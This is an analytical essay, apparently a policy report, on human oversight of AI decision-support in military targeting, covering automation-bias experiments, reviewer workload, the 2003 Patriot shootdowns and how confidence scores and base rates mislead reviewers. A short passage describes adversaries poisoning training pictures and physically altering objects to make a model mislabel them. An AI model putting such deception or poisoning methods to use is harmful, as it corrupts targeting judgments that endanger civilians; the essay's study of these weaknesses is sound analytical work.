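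Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it certainly made the participants' decisions worse, but it is less clear that they reasoned badly. They did not know that the advice was random, they received no feedback on their performance, and the robot had introduced itself as a fallible partner that could process images. A person who is unsure what a picture showed has some reason to listen to such a partner. But military reviewers can easily be in the same position, unsure of what they remember from a drone feed and advised by a system whose accuracy in the town being watched nobody has measured. The researchers did not try to replicate how armed forces identify targets, and their results do not show what trained soldiers would have done in the same task.

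### Would an officer rather hear it from a person?

The study with the largest military sample is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged possible strikes using intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or distrust it because of its limits and because it was unclear who would answer for its mistakes.

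In one study, participants trusted the machine less than human officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the officers, and the difference was largest when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians or their property. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. The difference disappeared when participants got more detailed information. A reader commenting on the study under security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes the second experiment as showing three pieces of source data for each strike.

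These results count against the idea that soldiers will believe something because a computer produced it. They don't show that the participants would have caught a wrong nomination, because reviewers can approve fewer strikes without rejecting more of the mistaken ones. Suppose a list of 100 nominations contains 80 real launchers and 20 drilling rigs misidentified as launchers. When the list comes from analysts, the officers approve all the launchers and ten of the rigs. When the same list comes from a machine, they approve 70 launchers and the same ten rigs. A researcher who counted approvals would correctly report that the officers distrust the machine, even though they approve strikes on just as many rigs.

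Officers can rely on a machine less than on a human analyst and still rely on it too much. If they approve nearly everything an analyst sends them and slightly less of what a machine sends them, they may be checking neither properly. Finding out would require planting errors in both kinds of nomination and counting how many the officers catch.

The extra reluctance when more civilians are at risk may be reasonable. An officer who thinks a machine's identification is less certain than an analyst's should expect less military advantage from the strike, and when many civilians are nearby, a small loss of expected advantage can make the strike unlawful. Whether the distrust was excessive depends on how accurate the real system is compared with the real analysts, which can't be measured using a replica.

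Participants in a study also know that researchers are looking at their answers. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the personnel would have behaved differently without that scrutiny, given reports that officers in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) repeats one such account, along with the Israeli military's reply that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently. A survey can't settle that dispute, since someone who is careful with a dozen invented strikes may be much less careful at the end of a shift.

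Research on American forces points to a similar mixture of interest and caution. In 2025, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment on trust in AI in the US military, in which people judge descriptions that vary in several features at once so that researchers can work out how much each feature counts. Kahn and colleagues cite this experiment with an earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and summarise the two as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and supervise it. Such views are a poor guide to how people respond to a particular piece of advice. In the West Point experiment, trust in AI did not predict who followed the machine when it was wrong.

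### How far do the results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. The 3.9% from West Point is a share of all easy rounds, while the 58% from Holbrook's experiment is a share of only the rounds in which the machine disagreed. It is fairer to compare how often people gave up a right answer when the machine contradicted it. Holbrook's figures imply that this happened a little over half the time. By the rough estimate above, it happened about one time in three among the young civilians who took the aircraft test and one time in ten among the cadets.

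The remaining difference fits with how well people could see the evidence. In the easy aircraft rounds, the picture showed enough of the wings and tail to settle the answer, so a cadet who had looked carefully had good reason to stick to it. In Holbrook's task, the symbol had disappeared by the time people answered, so they could not check it again. The Australian cadets had a moving picture in front of them and mostly relied on that. People probably keep to their own judgement when they have had a good look at the evidence and rely on the machine when they haven't. The support for this is indirect, because the experiments also tested different groups of people. Confirming it would require giving both tasks to the same soldiers.

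If this explanation is right, the reassuring results apply to only part of a reviewer's work. The cadet experiments used only things that people could see for themselves, and an analyst who looks at a sharp picture of the repair yard and a box marked "rocket launcher" is in much the same position. The analyst has far less to go on when the software translates a message from a dialect nobody on shift can read, or gives the yard's owner a score of 76 for membership of the opposing force. The score draws on thousands of calls and movements that no person could go through, and the analyst's own impression of the man, if there is one, is probably as faint as the impression left by a picture seen for two-thirds of a second.

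In all the experiments that measured mistakes, the machine was wrong about half the time. No armed force would keep using software that inaccurate. Users have good reason to trust a system that is right 95 times in 100, and that trust may make its five mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias among people whose software was consistently accurate than among people whose software varied in accuracy. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people would defer to a more accurate system.

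The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither shows how reliance on the model changes over months. In that time, one reviewer might learn that the model confuses cranes with launchers at dusk and rely on it less in those cases. Another might approve a few thousand good nominations and stop checking them carefully. Which happens probably depends on whether reviewers find out about the model's mistakes. The Australian cadets lost trust in the system when they saw a plainly wrong label, whereas Holbrook's participants never learned whether the robot had been right. Review teams may likewise learn nothing after a strike about who was in the building.

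Omission errors are almost entirely missing from this research. At West Point, people who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the lack of advice would have misled anyone. In Holbrook's first experiment, the robot gave an opinion every time. A suitable test would give some reviewers a map on which software had marked four of the five protected buildings around a target, and give others the same map with no marks. If the people with the marked map found the fifth building less often, the software would have made them less watchful.

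### Is automation bias the main danger?

Governments have tended to assume that reviewers will defer too much to the machine. This tendency, known as automation bias, has become a core concern in international talks on military AI, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration that calls for training to reduce it, and a draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons asks states to detect and correct it. Much of the legal and ethical writing goes further and predicts that human approval will become a formality.

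Shereshevsky objects that frequent repetition risks turning the claim that reviewers defer to machines into conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. He thinks writers on the law of war have mostly ignored research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Kahn and colleagues offer a reason for this neglect. People tend to blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act, so striking the wrong target causes more outrage than wrongly failing to strike a launcher. Their own example of aversion, the Vincennes, doesn't really fit because Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

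The experiments don't support the belief that soldiers defer to machines automatically, and the two cadet studies suggest that they don't when they can see the evidence. But deference doesn't have to be automatic to be a serious risk. People who had just practised the task still had an 8% chance of following bad advice on an easy picture, which is not small when the advice concerns whom to kill.

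Distrust of the machine can also endanger civilians. A sceptical reviewer approves fewer of the strikes a machine proposes, which may save some civilians, but may also disregard its warnings. Software might mark a child near a car or a clinic beside a yard, or identify the object in a stranger's hands as a camera. A reviewer who has stopped believing the software after a few bad labels may then fire when a more trusting one would have waited. The Israeli experiments compared only nominations, so they can't show whether officers discount a machine's warnings as heavily as its nominations.

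Shereshevsky sees a greater danger in the number of lawful targets that software can find. The law of war forbids certain attacks, but it does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have always left many alone, sometimes out of mercy or prudence and sometimes because they couldn't find them all. In work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, he argues that decision-support systems remove this practical limit. If analysts could once find a hundred lawful targets a year and software can propose fifty a day, an army can do far more damage without breaking any rule. Perfect reviewers would not prevent this, because every target they approved would be lawful. He presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems.

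Automation bias is still just as important under his argument, because reviewing more nominations also produces more mistakes. Suppose a staff reviews a hundred nominations a year and wrongly approves one. At fifty a day, with the same care over each, it would wrongly approve about 180 a year. An error rate that seemed tolerable in an experiment can therefore become intolerable in a campaign, even if reviewers are no more deferential than before.

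Sometimes operators defer to the machine because they are ordered to. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile in 2003 that killed three people in total. The automated system made an identification error, and established practice favoured leaving it on its automatic settings. The West Point researchers point out that an operator who follows a rule to accept the machine's classification is not showing automation bias in the psychological sense, because the organisation decided how far to trust the machine. An experiment that tests people individually and leaves them free to disagree with the machine would not detect this kind of failure.

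## What do short deadlines and long target lists do to review?

A staff that goes from reviewing a hundred nominations a year to fifty a day is unlikely to take the same care over each one, partly because each gets less time. More time would not fix every problem, though. Reviewers may also stop noticing things late in a long shift, get used to dismissing oddities because they rarely mean anything, or stop looking because the software has been reliable so far.

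### Fewer checks on each target

If the analyst has seven minutes for the repair yard, there is time to look at the box around the vehicle, read the translated message and compare the address with the no-strike list. There isn't time for another drone pass, which takes an hour, or to find someone who speaks the dialect. Those missing checks are the most likely to expose a mistake because they bring in evidence that the software never had. The checks that fit into seven minutes mostly go over the same picture and phone records again.

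In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent time shortages from those that commanders induce by expecting people to keep pace with software. A nuclear attack creates an inherent shortage because a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch, however well the defenders organise their work. Amoroso and colleagues' example of an induced shortage is Gaza, where anonymous Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff working on targets by their output and that some checks took about 20 seconds.

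The difference matters legally because a force must do whatever is "feasible" to verify a target. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force cannot use a time limit it deliberately imposed as an excuse for skipping precautions. On that view, a second drone pass over the yard might become unfeasible if the launcher were about to drive away, but not just because the commander wants a thousand targets by evening.

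Kahn and colleagues note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, workload and stress can make automation bias either worse or better. A hurried analyst might accept the label as the quickest answer, or ignore it and go with a first impression. Either way, the analyst doesn't read the evidence that could have shown whether the label was right.

### Watching for a mistake that seldom comes

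Psychologists have repeatedly found that vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period, declines as people watch computer networks for intrusions, supervise semi-automated trains or monitor industrial plants. A targeting officer may notice less in the tenth hour of a shift than in the first, even with as many minutes for each nomination.

The rarity of mistakes causes a different problem, which would affect even a reviewer who never tired. Suppose that something about the picture looks odd in 60% of the cases where the software has mistaken a drilling rig for a launcher, and in 10% of the cases where it has found a real launcher. If half of all nominations are wrong, an oddity means a mistake about 86% of the time. If only 5% are wrong, it means a mistake 24% of the time, and if 1% are wrong, about 6%. In the last two cases, a reviewer who follows up an oddity will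 usually find a real launcher, and after a few weeks many people would stop following them up.

People also check less when they think they know how a machine behaves. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults in a simulated cockpit. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched four dials and corrected any that drifted. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. For some participants the computer caught 14 in every block, for some it caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting dial.

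People who worked with a computer whose reliability varied soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap widened over four half-hour sessions. The researchers had told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable. When they switched it off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

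The idea that automation causes more errors of trust when its accuracy is constant than when it varies comes from an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The level of accuracy turned out not to matter, as people were about as careless with a computer that always caught 9 of 16 faults as with one that always caught 14. The researchers think that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on and stop updating it if the machine's behaviour doesn't change. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two computers.

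*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the fuller results, from two experiments with 40 people. The gap was substantial after about 20 minutes, but when watching the dials was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently whether or not the computer was consistent. So the carelessness came from having other things to do, and not simply from boredom. A reviewer who is also answering messages and preparing the next brief is more at risk of missing errors than one who is only reviewing targets.

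The cockpit task tested omission errors, since people had to notice what the computer had missed. The closest equivalent in targeting is failing to notice a clinic that nobody marked on the map. The results are weaker evidence about whether a reviewer will reject a wrong label. Experience may not help much with either kind of error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

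A reviewer's fixed opinion of a model is especially risky when the model gets worse without warning, which Tan et al. call silent reliability degradation. A model that was right 95% of the time in one province may do much worse in the next, where farmers drill for water. Nothing on the screen changes, so the reviewer can only infer the decline from a few scattered odd cases.

### A thousand nominations a day

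An invented example shows how a long target list can weaken review. Software produces 1,000 nominations a day, and the staff have 120 reviewer-hours a day to check them, or 7.2 minutes each. Fifty of the nominations (5%) are wrong. A check of about seven minutes catches 30% of the wrong ones, and an hour-long check catches 80%. For simplicity, the reviewers never reject a correct nomination.

| | 7.2 minutes each | One hour each |
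|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-hours needed per day | 120 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations caught | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 35 | 10 |
| Share of approved nominations that are wrong | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The quick review lowers the share of wrong targets only from 5% to 3.6%, even though a person looks at every one. The longer check lets through fewer than a third as many mistakes but needs over eight times the staff. If the staff spent the same 120 hours on hour-long checks, they could review only 120 nominations a day, and about one wrong target would get through.

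The volume in the example is realistic. The American military used AI to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, and the Maven programme says it has since reached 5,000 in a day. At 5,000 a day, 120 reviewer-hours would leave 86 seconds for each target. Nobody has published how many hours the real reviewers had or what share of mistakes they caught, so the catch rates in the example are guesses. The example also assumes that a longer look helps. If all 50 mistakes came from the same bad threshold, spending an hour on each folder might catch few of them.

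All 985 nominations that pass the quick review would have a person's approval on record. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that such approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Why a queue makes waiting harder

Action bias is preferring to act when waiting would be better. An officer with this bias might approve a strike on the yard because it feels like progress, even though another hour of watching would carry little risk and might reveal a drilling rig. But people also tend to blame harmful acts more than harmful failures to act, which should make reviewers hesitate.

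A queue of ready nominations may weaken this hesitation by making approval the easy default, even though approval leads to an attack. Each nomination arrives with a picture, a suggested weapon and a casualty estimate. The reviewer can approve it with a click, and the staff then carry it forward. Rejecting it requires giving a reason, and waiting requires finding a drone and explaining the delay.

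Amoroso and colleagues make a similar argument using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Reviewers can see the list of targets but have to imagine the alternatives to striking them. Blame also matters, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides the software will answer for it personally, while one who approves a bad nomination can blame the software. If superiors also count approvals, time spent carefully rejecting a target looks unproductive.

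This argument rests on general psychology and a few anonymous accounts, and the best military experiment gives it little support. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were less willing to approve strikes proposed by a machine. But they were answering a survey, with no superior counting their approvals and no growing backlog of cases, so the experiment didn't test the conditions that are supposed to cause the bias.

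### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and launches missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for decades and led the US Army's research into its failures in 2003. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for fighting off nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where far more things can confuse it.

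During the invasion of Iraq, crews used the Patriot air defense system to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine such missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in 30 days. The crews were therefore looking for one enemy missile among more than 4,000 friendly flights.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be heading straight for the Patriot crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The crew sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because of a power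 failure that the Tornado's cockpit did not display. They then fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

The crew had little basis for challenging the classification. Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The ministry's inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

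Firing early can be a reasonable choice rather than a bias. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) consider a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile. Letting a real one through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 deaths and ten, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 1%. The case for speed was weaker with the Tornado, because the suspected anti-radiation missile would have threatened a radar and the people around it, so the possible losses from firing and from waiting were much closer.

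After that accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. The extra human step failed because the officer misunderstood what the system would do next. Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode.

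These mistakes were extremely rare, about one for every 20,000 flights. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the whole war, so two friendly aircraft made up 18% of them. A crew could have watched the system handle friendly traffic correctly for weeks and learned almost nothing about how far to trust it when it recommended firing.

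Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that it is unrealistic to expect this of them. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

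Hawley warns against blaming the operators. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover the problem. The shootdowns therefore suggest that a minute of human supervision adds little when the crew has no independent information and has learned to trust the system. They are weak evidence about how an individual who was free to choose would treat a machine's advice.

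### When every target is lawful

Better review would reduce the number of wrong strikes, but Shereshevsky and Shany worry about the number of correct ones, which it would not reduce. Once software makes lawful targets easy to find, an army's restraint depends on conscience and on practical concerns such as saving ammunition. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because mercy and prudence then do little to restrain an army.

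Reviewing cases one at a time cannot reveal this problem, because reviewers judge the proportionality of each attack separately. Suppose a thousand strikes each destroy a real launcher and kill two civilians, and every reviewer reasonably decides that two deaths are not excessive. Two thousand civilians die without anyone having had to decide whether the campaign was worth that many lives. If the staff could find only twenty launchers, forty civilians would die, although the reviewers would be applying the same rule.

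The argument is weaker for an army that runs out of bombs before targets. A longer list would let its commanders choose more valuable targets or ones with fewer civilians nearby, and the harm might fall. So the loss of restraint depends on having plenty of weapons as well as plenty of targets. The pace of American strikes on Iran suggests that the United States had both. Shereshevsky accepts that software could also help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

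He and Shany explore one response, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on this software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. A fixed threshold would also do little to limit total civilian harm, since a thousand strikes could each stay just below it. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would come closer to replacing the lost restraint because it would shorten the target list.

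### Can faster software give reviewers more time?

Faster tools can leave more time for careful review. Writing for Perry World House, Lauren Kahn says AI could, "in a perfect world", handle technical details and give people more time for larger questions such as whether a strike is legal. An analyst who once spent all morning searching for footage of the repair yard might now find it in a minute and spend the morning getting a second angle. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that human operators could not cope with a large salvo of missiles without a high level of automation.

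For this to work, the reviewers have to keep the time that the software saves. If it halves the work on each folder and the commander then asks for twice as many folders, the reviewers gain no time. Checking the software must also take less time than the software saves. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it would in nuclear early warning, where a single false alarm could be catastrophic and people would have to verify every detection. Finally, reviewers must be able to use the extra time to get new evidence. For example, a free hour helps with the message about "tubes" only if a translator is on duty.

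The reviewers also need a way to tell which cases are hard. Suppose the staff in the invented example spend 100 of their 120 hours on the 100 nominations that the software marks as most doubtful. The other 900 get 80 seconds each, enough to catch perhaps 10% of the mistakes among them. If the doubtful 100 include 30 of the 50 wrong nominations, the staff miss 24 mistakes, compared with 35 when every case got seven minutes. If the doubtful 100 are no better than a random sample, they include only five of the mistakes, and the staff miss about 41. To do better than equal treatment, they have to include at least 15, three times as many as expected by chance. The method therefore depends on the software giving low confidence to its mistakes, and a drilling rig that it labelled a rocket launcher with high confidence would get only 80 seconds.

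## How can a reviewer misread uncertainty in a machine's assessment?

Spending extra time on the cases that software marks as doubtful works only if the software gives its mistakes low confidence scores. Often it can't, because a score reflects only some of the reasons for doubt. A reviewer can also misread a reliable score by forgetting how rare real targets are, or may never see the score because an earlier analyst replaced it with a word such as "probable".

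### What a score can and cannot reflect

The model labelled the long vehicle in the repair yard "rocket launcher, 0.84". Its score best reflects uncertainty about the picture. Haze, netting or a poor angle hides the features the model uses, so a blurred launcher will usually score lower than a sharp one. The score can also reflect some uncertainty about what the vehicle is. If the vehicle looks partly like a crane, and the developers trained the model on cranes, "launcher" should score lower.

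How exact a label must be depends on its use. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, points out that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from the newer T-90. A score of 0.95 for "tank" doesn't indicate which model it is. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite pictures for the US government.

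A score for an object contains almost no information about intent. The picture may show men carrying tubes, but not whether they plan to fire them or sell them for scrap. Wood and Rebera argue that a system may correctly identify enemy fighters and still miss facts that should make a commander hesitate to attack them, because nobody can train it on every factor that matters.

A score can also mislead a reviewer when the data behind it are old. It describes the picture that the model received, so a launcher that drove away on Wednesday still scores 0.84 on Friday if the latest picture is from Tuesday. Designers could make scores fall as the data age, but they would need a separate rule for each kind of fact, since a truck's position may be out of date in minutes while a building's use may stay the same for years. A building's use may also change without anyone correcting the file. For example,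 *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school that a missile hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

Deception can raise a machine's confidence score. A good plywood launcher may score as well as a real one, because its builders copied the features that identify a launcher. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, lists subtler methods in a 2026 report. An enemy could corrupt the training pictures so that the model learns to mislabel a type of vehicle. It could also alter an object slightly, as researchers did when they put tape on a stop sign and a model classified it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. A person would still recognise the stop sign, which is one of the group's reasons for keeping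 people involved. Human review offers less protection against plywood decoys, because armies have long built decoys to fool people.

### Why a score can stay high as accuracy falls

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If developers collect 1,000 boxes that a well-calibrated model scored at 0.84, about 840 of the labels will be correct. A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If half the vehicles in a test are launchers, a model that scores every vehicle at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

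A score can be high even when the model's training data included nothing like the object. In one common design, the model gives each of its categories a raw score, then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the vehicle in the yard is a drilling rig, which the developers never made a category, and the raw scores are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "crane". The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so "launcher" gets 54.6 out of 64.7, or 0.84.

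The result depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. If the vehicle is a poor match for everything and all three raw scores fall by three points, to 1, −1 and −2, "launcher" still gets 0.84. In this design, the final score measures how much better "launcher" fits than the model's other options, so it can be high even when every option is wrong.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested whether models' confidence estimates stay reliable under unfamiliar conditions. They gave image-recognition models increasingly distorted pictures and compared several ways of estimating confidence. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration generally worsened. Good calibration on ordinary test pictures did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Averaging the answers of several separately trained models helped. A manufacturer's test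 report can therefore be honest and still be a poor guide to how far a reviewer can trust the system's confidence in a new area.

ARI goes further and argues that neither the operator nor the system can recognise such failures in real time. This claim is a little too strong, because software can compare new pictures with the training pictures and warn about large differences. But a drilling rig under netting in ordinary daylight may not look different enough to set off a warning.

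Maven had this problem in Ukraine in 2022, when its early models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). The Americans gathered more satellite pictures, had the models retrained overnight, and began finding Russian vehicles. A system can therefore recover quickly from unfamiliar conditions if its users notice the problem and can get new data. Pierson warns that the usual American approval process makes this harder, because it freezes a model at the version officials approved while enemies keep changing their equipment and camouflage.

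New data may also be hard to get. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) covers a test of identification software on the F-35 and notes that rival countries hide what their aircraft can do, which leaves developers short of good training examples.

### Accuracy figures from the field

Public accuracy figures for military target recognition are few and mostly old. Maven's first product, which detected objects in drone video, went to the Middle East in December 2017. A week into its combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In figures that became public in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse away from the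 deserts that dominated its training data. These tests used different tasks, so the drop from 80% to 60% doesn't mean Maven got worse.

Both figures are old, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Newer official statements are vaguer. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the agency has accredited two models, one in its own Maven programme, using a standard form that records how each was evaluated. The US Army has tested target recognition for drones with an operational unit, but ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* gives no accuracy rate. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, said in March 2026 that target recognition on the autonomous drones she investigated had not been successful. Part of the problem was fitting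 the software to many kinds of drone, so this isn't a measure of how well the models recognise targets.

Even with a current figure of 95%, a reviewer could not work out how likely a flagged object is to be a launcher. If the figure means that the software finds 95% of launchers, the reviewer also needs to know how often it mistakes drilling rigs for launchers and how common launchers are.

### When most of the people flagged are civilians

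Suppose a system examines 10,000 people, of whom 200 are fighters, a base rate of 2%. It flags 90% of the fighters (180 people) and 5% of the other 9,800 (490 people). Of the 670 people flagged, 180, or 27%, are fighters. A reviewer who knows that the system flags 90% of fighters might assume that a flagged person is 90% likely to be a fighter, when that person is much more likely to be a civilian.

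Overall accuracy would mislead the reviewer even more. The system classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its makers could truthfully call it 95% accurate, even though a system that flagged nobody would score higher, at 98%.

The answer changes with the base rate, even if the software works exactly as well as before:

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
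|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The same arithmetic can make the vehicle's score of 0.84 miscalibrated. Suppose the developers calibrated the score on pictures in which half the long vehicles were launchers. In a town where one long vehicle in 20 is a launcher, a score of 0.84 would correspond to a probability of about 22%, even with equally good pictures. The analyst can't work this out without estimating how many launchers and drilling rigs are in the area, and any estimate will be rough.

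People are bad at this kind of calculation, even if they use test results at work. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrongly positive for 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

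The term "rate of false positives" adds to the confusion. Wolf defines it as the rate at which a system wrongly classifies civilians as targets, which is 5% in the example. But some of Wolf's examples use it for the share of proposed targets who are civilians, which is 73%. An official who asks for the "false positive rate" and hears "5%" could badly underestimate the danger to the people on the list.

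An independent second source can help a great deal. Suppose the staff have informants who know the town, have never seen the phone data, and are as accurate as the software. They would name 162 of the 180 flagged fighters and about 25 of the 490 other flagged people, so 87% of the people picked out by both sources would be fighters. A second program that reads the same phone record in the same way would flag the same 670 people, and the figure would stay at 27%.

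Most pairs of sources are probably somewhere between these extremes. An informant may suspect a man because he often visits his cousin in the militia, and the same cousin may explain the suspicious calls on his phone. If the informants also named half of the wrongly flagged people, the figure would rise only to 40%. A check made by a person does not necessarily help much either. Wolf mentions confirming that a proposed target is male as an example of a check the software has not already made. If all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, that check raises the share of fighters from 27% to 42%, so most of the remaining men are still civilians.

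Maven's many data feeds could let reviewers compare independent evidence. But GZERO Media (2026) summarises Manson's view that the process now moves so fast that reviewers are gradually losing the ability to cross-check. The number of feeds also overstates the amount of independent evidence if several follow the same phone.

Base rates can also make a weak model usable. People told Manson that in a war with China, American forces might accept poorer recognition at sea than in a city, because if commercial ships had been given time to leave an area, nearly everything still there would be hostile. The danger is in assuming that they all left, since planners would then mistake a fishing boat with a broken engine for an enemy vessel.

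### Percentages, words and missing caveats

Analysts have long expressed doubt in words, which readers interpret very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, describes a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65/35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

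Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies to American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave readers sentences from reports of the UN's climate panel, which has a similar table of definitions. Even readers who had the definitions in front of them often took the words to mean something else, and generally placed them closer to the middle of the scale. A commander could likewise read "very likely a launcher" and be less sure than the analyst intended.

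A reviewer can also misread the word "confidence". In the directive, an analyst's confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning, while likelihood concerns how probable the event is. An analyst might call something likely with low confidence because the whole case depends on one informant. A model's confidence score is closer to a likelihood, so a commander who hears that a label has "high confidence" may wrongly conclude that several good sources support it.

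Staff can leave out an analyst's doubts when they condense a folder into a brief, and software that writes in sentences could leave them out in one step. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that soldiers at an exercise in Morocco questioned Maven in plain English through Anthropic's language model Claude. If someone asks what is in a yard and the answer is "A rocket launcher is located at" followed by exact coordinates, those coordinates can make the identification seem just as certain as the location.

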